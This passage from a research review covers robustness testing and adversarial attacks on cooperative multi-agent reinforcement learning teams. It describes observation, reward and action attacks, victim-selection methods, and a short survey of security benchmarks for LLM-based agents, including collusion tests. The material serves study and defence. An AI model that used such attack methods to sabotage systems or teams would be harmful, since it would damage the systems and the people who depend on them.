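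Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 as a replacement for SMAC. It randomizes unit types and starting positions in each episode, so agents cannot succeed by following a fixed timetable of actions. In a harder version, only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it, so the others depend on what that agent does.

The most thorough later audit examined environments instead of papers. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO teams with and without memory in 37 scenarios, with ten seeds each. Memory reliably raised returns in only 16 scenarios, but that count depends a good deal on which scenarios were included. Of the 21 where memory did not help, 16 are kitchen layouts from the cooking game Overcooked, and in five of those layouts the agents observe the full state. Memory helped on all 12 maps in SMAX, a lighter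 imitation of SMAC. This is consistent with the open-loop result, since a team may win without using observations and still do better with more information, and SMAX is a different simulator.

Tessera and colleagues found that the agents' actions depended on their history in all 37 scenarios, including those where memory brought no benefit. Even in those scenarios, a false reading could therefore mislead a team after the sensor has recovered, so they may still be suitable for studying this effect.

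Tessera and colleagues also ran a small robustness test. They first estimated how much an agent's observation reveals about its next action, which is zero if the agent ignores its observations. They then added random noise to the observations of IPPO teams in two MPE tasks, up to half the normal variation of each input. Performance fell further in the task where actions depended more on observations. Two tasks are too few to establish a rule, and they warn that a strong statistical link between observations and actions does not guarantee sensitivity to noise. They point out that a team that relies on fixed conventions may tolerate sensor noise but fail when a teammate behaves differently.

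### Many algorithms, many scenarios

SMAC and MPE dominate, but the rest of the field is very scattered. Gorsane and colleagues counted 150 algorithms in the 75 papers, and about 110 of them appeared in only one paper. They also counted 29 environments with 164 scenarios in total. Testing every algorithm on every scenario would mean 24,600 combinations, even without disturbances. Many of these combinations are impossible, for instance because an algorithm cannot handle continuous actions, but even a small fraction of them is more than one laboratory can test.

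This variety slows robustness testing because results don't accumulate. If a paper shows that a new algorithm withstands sensor noise on one map, and no other paper uses that algorithm, nobody learns whether the result holds elsewhere. The next group starts again with another algorithm and its own tests.

Papers that name the same algorithm may not run the same version of it. Singh and colleagues point out that QMIX remains competitive with newer methods if its settings are right, so a paper that used poor settings may have beaten a weak version of it. Similarly, only 10 of the 75 earlier papers used MAPPO, although Yu and colleagues had shown in 2021 that it could match more complicated methods. Scores continued to differ even after the EPyMARL library was released. Settings can affect robustness as well as ordinary performance.

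The original MADDPG gave each agent its own network, but most implementations let all agents share one. Gorsane and colleagues counted both versions as MADDPG, which is reasonable for a survey of popularity. But in a robustness test the two versions could fail in quite different ways, because when agents share a network, an input that fools one may well fool them all.

It is less clear how much variety explains the gap between single-agent and team testing. Neither count includes a matching figure for single-agent papers, which also use many algorithms and environments. Team testing also involves extra choices, such as the number of agents and whether they share a network. These choices plausibly make results harder to combine, but nobody in these reviews measured the difference.

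### Surveys of attacks

The counts so far concern ordinary performance. The main survey of attacks is *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2024 ("SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a type of survey common in computer security). Standen and colleagues searched major conferences from 2010 onwards for work on attacks against reinforcement learning and multi-agent learning, and added papers that cited three well-known studies. Of the 350 papers they found, 85 passed screening and 57 made the final set. Every paper had to contain experiments and deal with attacks on trained agents, so the survey excluded poisoned training data and accidental faults.

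They sort the attacks into five "attack vectors", meaning routes by which an attacker can reach an agent:

| Attack vector | What the attacker does | Attack papers |
|---|---|---|
| Observation perturbation | Alters what an agent receives from its sensors | The largest group |
| Action perturbation | Alters an action after the agent has chosen it | 5 |
| Communication perturbation | Intercepts a message and alters it | 2 |
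| Malicious communications | Sends harmful messages of its own | 2 |
| Natural adversarial examples | Takes legal actions that lead others into situations they handle badly | 6 |

Adversarial policies belong in the last row. The counts are small, and even smaller for teams. All five papers on action perturbation attacked single agents, and one of the two on altered messages attacked an object-recognition system that was not trained by reinforcement learning. However, the survey omits MARLSafe, which had attacked the actions of SMAC teams in April 2022.

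Standen and colleagues name several gaps:

- Researchers had hardly studied attacks on several agents at once, or attacks that switch from one agent to another during an episode. Some defences assume that the attacker reaches every agent.
- Nobody had compared teams whose agents share a policy with teams whose agents differ. Standen and colleagues suspect that identical agents are more vulnerable.
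- Authors often tested a defence only against the attack it was designed to stop. Of the ten methods listed that retrain agents on attacked inputs, nine address observations and one addresses messages.

They also noticed that a Dec-POMDP has no place for an attacker, because everyone in it shares one reward. Their proposed extension attaches the attack to individual agents. For observations, slightly simplified, it reads

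$$o'_i = \begin{cases} v_i(o_i, \Delta_i, \Sigma_i(s)) & \text{if } \Theta_i(s) \le \alpha \\ o_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ is the function that falsifies agent $i$'s observation $o_i$. The term $\Delta_i$ limits the size of the change, $\Sigma_i(s)$ selects which parts of the observation it affects in state $s$, and $\Theta_i(s)$, compared with a threshold $\alpha$, determines whether the attack happens in that state. The subscript $i$ specifies which agent is under attack, which none of the seven fields of RobustRLlib does.

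Single-agent test suites also lack a common standard. Mohan and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with image classification and other supervised learning, where tools such as RobustBench and Foolbox gave researchers common attacks and procedures years ago. Researchers have also overlooked earlier surveys. In October 2025, Wu, Wang and colleagues reviewed attacks and defences from 2021 to 2025 in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and wrote that they knew of no earlier comprehensive review of the subject, although Standen and colleagues had cited four surveys of it in 2023.

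Research on agents built from large language models, which plan, use software tools and exchange messages, also tests single agents more often than groups. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) screened 1,634 records, kept 116 papers and listed ten security benchmarks. Only one of these, Colosseum, tests coordination between agents, by checking for collusion. Chu criticises testing agents singly when the threat is an attack that spreads between them. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a September review, ten of 11 benchmarks are for single agents. But such counts depend on what a review sets out to collect. *SoK* (2026), another September survey and unrelated to the one by Standen and colleagues, covers systems of several language-model agents, and 44 of its 197 works are mainly security evaluations of such systems.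 Tests for groups therefore exist, but few tests are widely used, even for language-model agents in general. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 93 of 124 benchmarks and datasets appear in exactly one paper.

### Less effort, or a harder problem?

Testing of teams may lag because researchers have put less work and computing power into it, not because teams are harder to test. The reviews lend this some support. Standen and colleagues' main search for attacks on reinforcement learning returned 160 papers, and their search for multi-agent learning returned 88. The search terms overlap and catch irrelevant papers, so the ratio is rough, but it is consistent with their remark that they found few attacks on teams and few defences.

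Computing demands have also affected how many training runs researchers do. They used to do 10 to 20 runs in an older StarCraft environment but settled on around five after SMAC arrived, and Gorsane and colleagues suspect that SMAC's higher computing demands were the reason. SMACv2 still needs a complete commercial video game running in the background. Faster simulation makes it practical to use more seeds. Tessera and colleagues trained their teams with ten seeds in every scenario, roughly 1,380 training runs in total, and some of their environments, including SMAX, run quickly on graphics processors.

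Limited resources can't be the whole explanation. It takes almost no work to report a standard deviation that the software has already calculated, or to state the number of evaluation episodes. Yet a third of papers left out the spread of their results, and the follow-up found little change. These omissions seem to come more from habit than from difficulty or a lack of resources. Greater effort also doesn't automatically produce common tests, as the fragmented work on single agents shows.

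The reviews give the least evidence on whether teams are harder to test than single agents. Isolating that difficulty would require giving a single-agent test and a team test equal time and computing power and comparing how reliable the results were, which none of the reviews did. The effect of difficulty is also hard to separate afterward from how much effort researchers made, since they may have avoided team tests because they expected them to take too much time and computing power and to be hard to interpret.

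## What theory says about why teams are harder to test

The reviews could not establish whether team testing lags because of a lack of effort or because it is harder. Mathematical results can help answer this because they hold however much work a laboratory puts in. They give some good reasons why teams take more work to test. But some commonly cited difficulties affect single agents just as much, or affect training rather than testing.

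### The other agents as part of the environment

When agent 1 takes an action $a_1$ in state $s$, the next state also depends on the actions of all the others, written $a_{-1}$. If their policies $\pi_{-1}$ are fixed, agent 1 in effect faces an average over what they might do:

$$P_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_{-1}} \pi_{-1}(a_{-1} \mid s)\, T(s, (a_1, a_{-1}), s')$$

*Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) proves that Agent 1 has the same distribution of states and actions, and the same expected return, in the averaged environment as in the full game.

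Suppose a warehouse door opens only if two robots push it together. The second robot pushes with probability 0.9, so when the first robot pushes, the door opens 90% of the time. If noise on the second robot's camera cuts that probability to 0.5, the first robot's pushes succeed only half the time, even though its sensors, its policy and the door haven't changed. A tester who watched only the first robot might wrongly conclude that the door had jammed.

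Malenfant also gives a limit on how much agent 1's environment can change. The distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. For the second robot, this distance is 0.4. The absolute changes in agent 1's transition probabilities add up to at most twice the distance. In the example, the probability that the door opens falls by 0.4 and the probability that it stays shut rises by 0.4, so the changes add up to 0.8, which equals the limit.

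Small changes can add up over an episode. If a partner's action probabilities shift by 0.01 at every step, the same analysis gives an upper limit of 50 percentage points on the change in the team's success rate over 50 steps. Most shifts will have a much smaller effect.

The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state and that agent 1's partners act only on the current state. In a Dec-POMDP, the partners act on their histories, so the averaged environment must include their memories, which agent 1 cannot observe.

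### Frozen teams and learning teams

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls non-stationarity the fundamental challenge that distinguishes multi-agent from single-agent learning. That may well be true of learning. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017), which introduced MADDPG, points out that an agent can't safely learn from stored experience if its teammates have changed since. MADDPG's critics avoid this problem because they receive all agents' actions, and once those are known, the probability of the next state no longer depends on any agent's policy.

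None of this applies to a frozen team. If the disturbance follows a fixed rule, the whole system is a fixed random process, so averages over a thousand runs today and a thousand next month will differ only by chance. In the door example, the partner's 0.9 and 0.5 belong to two test conditions, and neither value changes while the tester measures it.

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a fixed rule falsifies the agents' observations, the disturbed task is still a Dec-POMDP. Fixing one side's behavior also helps attackers. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) shows that when the victim's policy is fixed, a two-player game becomes a Markov decision process for the attacker, so ordinary single-agent algorithms can train the attack.

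Non-stationarity comes back in three kinds of test:

- **The agents keep learning after deployment.** Their robustness scores then go out of date. If each update shifts a partner's action probabilities by 0.001, Malenfant's limit allows the success rate in a 50-step task to change by up to 50 percentage points after only ten updates.
- **Attackers learn.** One attacker facing frozen victims has a stationary problem. Several attackers that learn separately change one another's environment, and if the victims retrain in response, both sides keep moving. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) has to allow for any policy the opponent might adopt between episodes, which its single-agent analysis does not.
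- **Training data are corrupted.** A false reward changes what one agent learns, which changes the experience its teammates learn from, and their new behaviour then affects the first agent.

Learning can also become harder as agents are added. If a team earns a reward only when every agent picks the first of two actions, and all of them start by choosing at random, one trial earns the reward with probability $0.5^N$, or about one in a thousand for ten agents. Lowe and colleagues use a similar example to show that a learning step based on one trial rarely points in the right direction. (Their printed version also rewards the team when all agents pick the second action. That would make the true gradient zero at the starting point, so the argument needs the narrower reward.) The same problem can affect a group of attackers that must act together to do any damage.

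### Counting the victim sets

For frozen teams, a bigger problem is the number of possible tests. A test of one agent has only one possible victim. With ten distinct agents and up to three victims, the number of victim sets is

$$\binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{2} + \binom{10}{3} = 10 + 45 + 120 = 175$$

Suppose a tester wants to try three entry points (observations, actions and timing), three attack types (random, gradient-based and learned) and four budgets. That makes 36 conditions for one agent and $175 \times 36 = 6{,}300$ for the team's 175 victim sets. The largest voltage-control task mentioned earlier has 38 agents, which gives 9,177 victim sets and 330,372 conditions.

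These figures assume that all victims in a test have the same budget. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) allow each victim to have its own budget. If each victim's budget can independently take any of the four values, the number of conditions for ten agents rises from 6,300 to 75,960.

Learned attacks add the most to the testing work. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that an attacker trained for one set of victims needs retraining when the victims change. If every combination of victims, entry point and budget needs its own attacker, the tester has to train 2,100 attackers for the team and 12 for the single agent.

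How much of this work is necessary depends on the kind of score. A random sample of victim sets may be enough to estimate an average, and the sample size needed depends on how much results vary, not directly on how many sets exist. A worst case is much easier to miss. If only one of the 175 sets is disastrous, a random sample of 20 has an 11% chance of including it.

Testing agents one at a time can miss failures that occur only when several agents are lost together. Suppose two robots can each clear a blocked aisle. Deliveries continue if either robot is lost but stop if both are, so tests with one victim don't reveal the problem. The *Vulnerable Agent Identification* paper proves that finding the most damaging set of a given size is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The proof is based on a known hard problem, choosing a limited number of overlapping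 sets that together cover as many items as possible. There are about $6 \times 10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 victims from 1,000 agents. The theorem applies to finding a guaranteed worst case, and existing search methods can find damaging sets without that guarantee.

A tester also can't judge the damage from the victims' behaviour alone. Zhou and colleagues note that one agent's bad decision can make a whole team fail, but *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds that it doesn't necessarily. Testers could try to predict the effect with the critic or mixing network from training, but they often don't have it. It also learned from teams whose members were all trying to choose their best actions, so its estimates may be wrong when one of them is not.

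The shared reward can even hide one agent's mistake. In an example from *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), one agent wrongly walks away from a resource just as its teammate collects another, and the team still receives a positive reward.

### When agents differ

If the ten agents were fully interchangeable, only the number of victims would matter, so the 175 sets would shrink to three and the 6,300 conditions to 108. Much of the extra work therefore comes from heterogeneity. The 2019 survey *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists heterogeneity as a separate problem from non-stationarity.

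Many teams fall between these extremes. On the SMAC map `2s3z`, a team has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. It has ten possible pairs of victims but only three types of pair:

| Type of pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Two Stalkers | 1 |
| One Stalker and one Zealot | 6 |
| Two Zealots | 3 |

With up to three victims, the 25 sets fall into eight types. A tester could try one set of each type, but two sets of the same type may give different results. A Zealot at the front of the group may matter more than one at the back, and with SMAC's fixed starting positions the same Zealot starts at the front every time. *Vulnerable Agent Identification* gives similar reasons why some agents can be especially vulnerable even in very large teams of similar agents: they may start differently, be in different local states, or interact with different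 neighbours. Random starting positions, as in SMACv2, would even out some of these differences over many episodes. Agents that share a network may also behave differently if each receives its own ID number as input.

Heterogeneity also makes the budget ambiguous. Han and colleagues, for example, use a single radius $d$ for all agents in their experiments, so no number in any agent's observation may change by more than $d$. If one warehouse robot measures distances from 0 to 10 metres and another measures brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, then $d = 0.1$ allows the distance to be wrong by up to 1% of its range and the brightness by up to 10%.

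Putting all inputs on the same scale helps, but doesn't make the disturbances equal. An attacker who can change each of 100 inputs by 0.1 can move the whole observation by a distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$. With ten inputs, the distance is about 0.32. The same disturbance to a distance sensor can also affect one robot more than another, because one may need the sensor at every junction while the other mostly follows a painted line and hardly uses it.

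Action budgets have a similar problem, because even if $\epsilon$ is the same for every agent, one wrong action by a robot carrying glass may do more harm than ten by a robot carrying towels.

### When no policy is best everywhere

Han and colleagues show that when observations are falsified, a most robust team may not exist. Testers would then have no best team against which to measure how far others fall short.

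In their model, each agent has its own adversary, which knows the true state and chooses what state to report to the agent from a permitted set. The agents share a reward and act on the reports. For a joint policy $\pi$ and a joint adversary policy $\chi$, let $V_{\pi,\chi}(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$. The worst-case value of $\pi$ is

$$\bar{V}_\pi(s) = \min_\chi V_{\pi,\chi}(s)$$

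Han and colleagues prove that sometimes no policy has the highest worst-case value from every state $s$, because an agent that can't tell two states apart may have to accept a lower worst-case value from one to get a higher one from the other.

For example, a parcel lies to the left or right of a robot, which earns 1 point if it turns the correct way. The adversary can report "left" or "right" regardless of where the parcel is. Always turning left has a worst-case value of 1 when the parcel is on the left and 0 when it is on the right, and always turning right has the opposite values. No policy can guarantee 1 in both cases.

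This example has only one robot, so the problem isn't specific to teams. Teams also have a second problem, with Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Han and colleagues define a robust version, in which each agent also faces its own adversary, and prove that it doesn't always exist either. Each state taken separately has an equilibrium, but the equilibria for different states may require different actions from agents that have received the same report.

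Han and colleagues propose a more modest objective, the worst-case value averaged over the starting states:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\bar{V}_\pi(s_0)\big]$$

A policy with the highest possible average provably exists if there are finitely many states and actions, but which policy that is can depend on how often each starting state occurs. If the parcel starts on the left 70% of the time, always turning left scores 0.7 and always turning right scores 0.3. If it starts there only 20% of the time, the scores are 0.2 and 0.8, so the ranking reverses.

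A worst-case score is still meaningful for any fixed team, because Han and colleagues prove that a most damaging adversary exists. Their proof treats the adversary's problem as an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary earns the negative of the team's reward. But the score depends on the starting states as well as the permitted disturbances, so two laboratories need the same distribution of starting states to compare their results. This matters especially in resilience tests, where each team has its own starting states.

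An experiment can also miss the worst case. Han and colleagues trained adversaries together with their robust algorithm, RMA3C, then used the same adversaries against other algorithms, including MAPPO. In a navigation task, MAPPO's average reward was −381.70 without disturbances, −523.83 with random noise and −572.39 with these adversaries. RMA3C averaged −390.20 with random noise and −400.82 with the adversaries. But by their definition, the most damaging adversary depends on the team it attacks. An adversary trained against MAPPO might have done more damage, so MAPPO's true worst case is probably lower than −572.39.

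### What a worst-case guarantee costs

Robust equilibria do exist in another model, the robust Markov game. The agents in this model see the true state, but the transition probabilities may differ from the nominal ones. Each agent $i$ tries to maximize its worst-case return over an uncertainty set, which contains all transition probabilities within a distance $\sigma_i$ of the nominal ones.

In *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024), Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues use a game between a fisherman and law enforcement to show how sensitive an equilibrium can be to a small change in the game. A parameter of the game differs slightly between two cities, at 0.049 and 0.051. One city's equilibrium leads to no punishment, while the other's ends with the fisherman losing his licence. They built the example to show this sensitivity,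 so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

Several groups have calculated how much data it takes to find a robust equilibrium. In the table, $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $A_i$ the number of actions open to agent $i$, and $\alpha$ the permitted error in return. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formulas omit constants, logarithms and the shared factor $\min(H, 1/\min_i \sigma_i)$. The last column gives the value of the part that depends on the actions, for ten agents with five actions each (or one agent with five).

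| Setting | Source | Samples | Action factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, simulator | Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues | $S H^3 A_1 / \alpha^2$ | 5 |
| Several agents, simulator: enough | Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues | $S H^3 \prod_i A_i / \alpha^2$ | 9,765,625 |
| Several agents, simulator: at least | Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues | $S H^3 \max_i A_i / \alpha^2$ | 5 |
| Several agents, simulator, special uncertainty set: enough | Shi, Gai and colleagues | $S H^6 \sum_i A_i / \alpha^4$ | 50 |
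| Several agents, no simulator: enough | Farhat and colleagues | $S H^3 \prod_i A_i / \alpha^2$ | 9,765,625 |

The number of joint actions is the product of the agents' action counts. For one agent, the amount of data proven sufficient matches the amount proven necessary. For several agents, the sufficient amount is far larger than the necessary amount, so these bounds don't show that a robust team needs millions of times more data.

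They also don't show that robustness causes the high sample requirement. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues assume that the simulator supplies the same number of samples for every state and joint action. With this kind of sampling, the best comparable bound for ordinary, non-robust games also contains the product, and the robust bound is lower for larger values of $\sigma_i$.

Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the product with a sum. They centre each agent's uncertainty set on its averaged transition probabilities, as in the formula for $P_1$ above, instead of treating every joint action of the others separately. They also settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate through shared random signals and no agent gains by ignoring them. A deployed team would need a way to share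 these signals.

The improved bound also has higher powers of $H$ and $1/\alpha$. For episodes of 100 steps, five actions per agent and a permitted error of 1 point of return, the bound with the sum is about five times as large as the one with the product when there are ten agents, and is smaller only with twelve or more. The two bounds apply to different uncertainty sets, so this compares the formulas, not two methods for the same task.

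Real teams may have to learn without a simulator. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) studies agents that learn only by acting in the nominal environment, and finds that learning efficiently this way can be impossible. The worst-case environment may lead to states that never occur in the nominal one, so the agents have no data about them. In a game built to show this, the total shortfall compared with an equilibrium grows in proportion to the number of episodes, whatever the algorithm.

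Farhat and colleagues prove their positive result for the kind of uncertainty set that Shi and colleagues use by assuming that each agent has failure states, which it can't leave and which give no reward. They don't need this assumption when they measure distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the bound then contains a factor of $\exp(2H^2)$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For ten steps, this factor is about $10^{87}$. They say that a factor based on the smallest transition probability can replace it.

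Farhat and colleagues also construct a game without unseen states in which the shortfall over $K$ episodes is at least on the order of $\sqrt{K \prod_i A_i}$. They argue that dependence on the number of joint actions may be inevitable, because agents must learn the whole model to find its worst case. But this result is for Nash equilibria, and Shi, Gai and colleagues note that finding these already takes exponentially many samples in ordinary games, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty comes from robustness. Farhat and colleagues leave open whether some algorithm could avoid this dependence in general.

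### Finding a good team and scoring one

Even with a perfect model of the environment, planning for a team is much harder than planning for one agent. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; originally a 2000 conference paper) examines how hard it is to decide whether some policy can reach a given total reward within a fixed number of steps. For one agent that sees the full state (a Markov decision process), this problem is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time. For one agent that sees only part of the state, it is PSPACE-complete, which probably rules out a polynomial-time method.

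Bernstein and colleagues proved that solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete. This rules out a polynomial-time method, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

Each agent in a team needs an action for every sequence of observations it might receive, without knowing what the others have observed. With two possible observations and ten steps, an agent has 2,046 possible sequences. If it has two actions, that gives $2^{2046}$ deterministic policies, and whichever it uses has to work with its teammates' policies. In a Markov decision process, by contrast, a planner can start at the last step and work backwards, choosing the best action in each state.

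These results cover the hardest cases, and some teams have structure that makes the problem easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is only NP-complete if the agents' observations together reveal the state and no agent affects another's movements or observations. If the agents also share a single goal state and every action carries the same penalty, it is P-complete.

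More importantly, a robustness test only has to score an existing team, not find the best one, and a tester can do that by running episodes. About 740 independent episodes are enough to estimate a success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence for a team of any size, although each episode takes longer to simulate with more agents.

At 740 episodes per condition, the 6,300 conditions require about 4.7 million episodes, compared with about 27,000 for the 36 single-agent conditions. A simulator that finishes 1,000 episodes a second would run the team's episodes in less than an hour and a half. At ten seconds per episode, a single machine would take about a year and a half. Whether a full test is practical therefore depends heavily on the simulator, and neither time includes training the 2,100 attackers. None of these theorems gives a minimum amount of computation for a test that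 tries only a sample of victim sets and uses strong attacks without proving that they are the worst possible.

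## Attack experiments on trained teams

In an attack experiment, the tester usually takes a trained team and searches for the changes that hurt it most within some budget. This can find bad disturbances even when the tester cannot prove which one is the worst. The attacks proposed for cooperative teams usually do a lot of damage, but how much depends heavily on which agents the attacker can reach, how often, and what the attacker knows.

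### One agent's observations

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a team of five that QMIX had trained for the SMAC map `2s3z`. They altered the observations of one agent, always the same one. Ideally, an attacker would follow a gradient from this agent's observation to the team's reward, but the agent picks a single action from a list, so no usable gradient connects the two. Lin and colleagues therefore split the attack into two steps:

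1. A learning algorithm takes control of the victim and learns which action costs the team most in each situation. The teammates' policies stay frozen.
2. The attacker searches for a small change to the victim's observation that makes the victim's own network choose that action.

In the warehouse, the attacker might find in the first step that stopping a robot at the busiest junction does the most harm, and in the second would falsify the robot's distance sensor readings so that it stops there. The second step uses the victim's network, so this is a white-box attack.

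The attack cut the team's average reward by 53%, from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%. The team lost every battle but kept almost half its reward because SMAC rewards damaging and killing enemies as well as winning.

Lin and colleagues also made the victim act at random, and this alone cut the win rate to 3.4%, so on this map the team can hardly win unless that one agent behaves sensibly. The attack is notable because it made the team fail by changing only what the agent observed.

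### Observations, rewards and actions

MARLSafe, the 2022 framework, widened the range of attacks. Guo and colleagues tested QMIX and MAPPO on `2s3z` and on `11m`, their own map with eleven Marines on each side. They ran 32 episodes per condition. These were the win rates:

| Map | Algorithm | Undisturbed | State test | Reward test | Action test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2s3z` | QMIX | 96.88% | 9.38% | 0% | 0% |
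| `2s3z` | MAPPO | 100% | 65.62% | 0% | 0% |
| `11m` | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.25% |
| `11m` | MAPPO | 100% | 31.25% | 0% | 0% |

The state test is a one-step gradient attack like the simplest one in RoAd-RL. It shifts every input by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the network's output for the action the agent would have chosen. Guo and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from 100% to below 15%, but the table shows that this is true only of QMIX, not of MAPPO.

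They suspect that MAPPO held up better because of its centralised training, but the attack may also have been weaker against MAPPO. QMIX's network outputs estimates of future reward, while MAPPO's outputs scores that the software converts into probabilities, so the same shift in the inputs may affect them differently. Also, lowering the output for the best action changes the agent's choice only if another action then has a higher output.

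The state test is somewhat reassuring about `2s3z`, one of the maps that a MAPPO team can win with a fixed timetable of actions. The MAPPO team in MARLSafe lost 11 of its 32 battles there under attack, so it was using its observations.

In the reward test, Guo and colleagues corrupted the training instead of attacking a trained team. They reversed the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each episode, and none of the resulting teams won a battle. The largest rewards in SMAC come from hurting and killing enemies and from winning. Suppose an episode pays 3 points on each of five steps and 0.1 on each of the other 45, for a total of 19.5. With the five large rewards reversed, the same play earns −10.5, while running away earns 0. An algorithm that learned perfectly from these rewards would run away, so a 0% win rate is little evidence of which algorithm is more fragile.

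Guo and colleagues report that the teams learned to flee. That fits the QMIX team on `11m`, which lost about two of its eleven agents per battle and killed no enemies. The MAPPO team on the same map lost all eleven agents and killed almost no enemies, so it must have learned something other than fleeing.

For the action test, Guo and colleagues replaced the first agent with a "traitor" trained to make the team lose. It saw only its own observations, and its teammates' policies were frozen. On `11m`, it hid behind the others while they fought and died. The researchers point out that ten Marines trained with these algorithms can beat eleven almost every time, which suggests that the traitor did more harm than a missing agent would have. But those ten had trained as a team of ten, so a fairer comparison would remove one Marine from the trained team of eleven.

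### Choosing the victims

Later attacks choose their victims, using three quite different rules.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, worked mainly with MAMuJoCo's divided robots, controlled by teams trained with MADDPG. Their attack, c-MBA, uses a learned model of the environment, $f$, which predicts the next state from the current state and the joint action. At each step it solves

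$$\min_{\Delta} \; d\big(f(s, \mathbf{a}),\, s_{\text{fail}}\big), \qquad a_i = \pi_i(o_i + \Delta_i)$$

so it looks for changes $\Delta_i$ to the victims' observations, within the budget, that bring the predicted next state as close as possible to a failure state $s_{\text{fail}}$. For a walking robot, the failure state could be one where its body is at ground level. Attackers who don't know what failure looks like can use the state that followed the lowest reward in their data. This worked as well as the expert's choice or better.

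A second network assigns each agent a weight. The weights add up to 1, and each agent's disturbance is multiplied by its weight. The search adjusts the weights and disturbances together, then selects the agents with the largest weights as victims. On a cheetah with six agents, at a budget of 0.05, this method reduced the reward by 33% more than attacking the best fixed agents, 80% more than attacking random agents and 35% more than choosing victims greedily at each step.

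These percentages compare one reduction with another, so they are easy to misread. On the four-legged ant, c-MBA's reduction was on average 806% larger than uniform noise's. If noise had lowered a team's score from 1,000 points to 980, a reduction 806% larger would be about 181 points, leaving the team with 819.

The attack worked even with an inaccurate environment model. On the ant, a model trained briefly on 200,000 steps had more than twice the prediction error of the best one, yet the attack did comparable damage. The attacker still needs the victims' policies, and needs every agent's observations to choose the victims.

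RTCA, the attack from *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), chooses new victims at every time step. It uses differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them to make new ones. Each of RTCA's 400 candidates lists the victims and a harmful action for each. The search forms a new candidate from three existing ones,

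$$D_{\text{new}} = D_1 + 0.5\,(D_2 - D_3)$$

mixes it with an old candidate, and keeps whichever has the lower predicted value for the team. The prediction comes from a network trained on the frozen team's play with some random actions added, so that it has also seen the consequences of mistakes. Once the search has picked victims and actions, a gradient step changes the victims' observations to induce those actions.

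Each input could change by at most 0.1, and each test had 32 episodes. These are the win rates of the QMIX teams:

| Map | No victims | RTCA, one victim | RTCA, two victims | Random noise, two victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `8m` | 97% | 84% | 29% | 90% |
| `2s3z` | 97% | 52% | 10% | 94% |
| `3s5z` | 90% | 32% | 0% | 94% |
| `3s6z` | 90% | 35% | 6% | 90% |

Adding a second victim greatly increased the damage, especially on `8m`, where all eight agents are Marines. RTCA wasn't always the strongest attack. With one victim on `8m`, PAAD, an attack adapted from single-agent work, left the QMIX team with a 77% win rate. The paper also suggests that random noise can improve agents' decisions, since it sometimes raised the win rate. With one victim on `8m`, the win rate rose from 97% to 100%, but that is a single extra win in 32 battles and no evidence of improvement.

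Because RTCA picks new victims at each step, the experiment also switched the other attacks' victims at each step, but at random. Pham and colleagues found that random switching usually did less damage than attacking the best fixed agents. Some of RTCA's advantage may therefore come from the other attacks being unable to keep a good victim.

When four or more of the eight agents on `3s5z` were victims, both RTCA and PAAD reduced the win rate to 0%, so it could no longer show which attack was stronger. The average reward still differed between the two, and PAAD was slightly more damaging when all eight QMIX agents were attacked.

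The third rule looks for agents likely to respond to an attack on a teammate. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, override actions directly. For one step, the Wolfpack attack makes a randomly chosen agent take the action with the lowest estimated value for the team. It then does the same to a group of other agents for the next three steps. To pick the group, it calculates how a learning update after the first attack would change each agent's estimates $Q^j$ to $\tilde{Q}^j$, and ranks the agents by

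$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{softmax}(Q^j)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(\tilde{Q}^j)\big)$$

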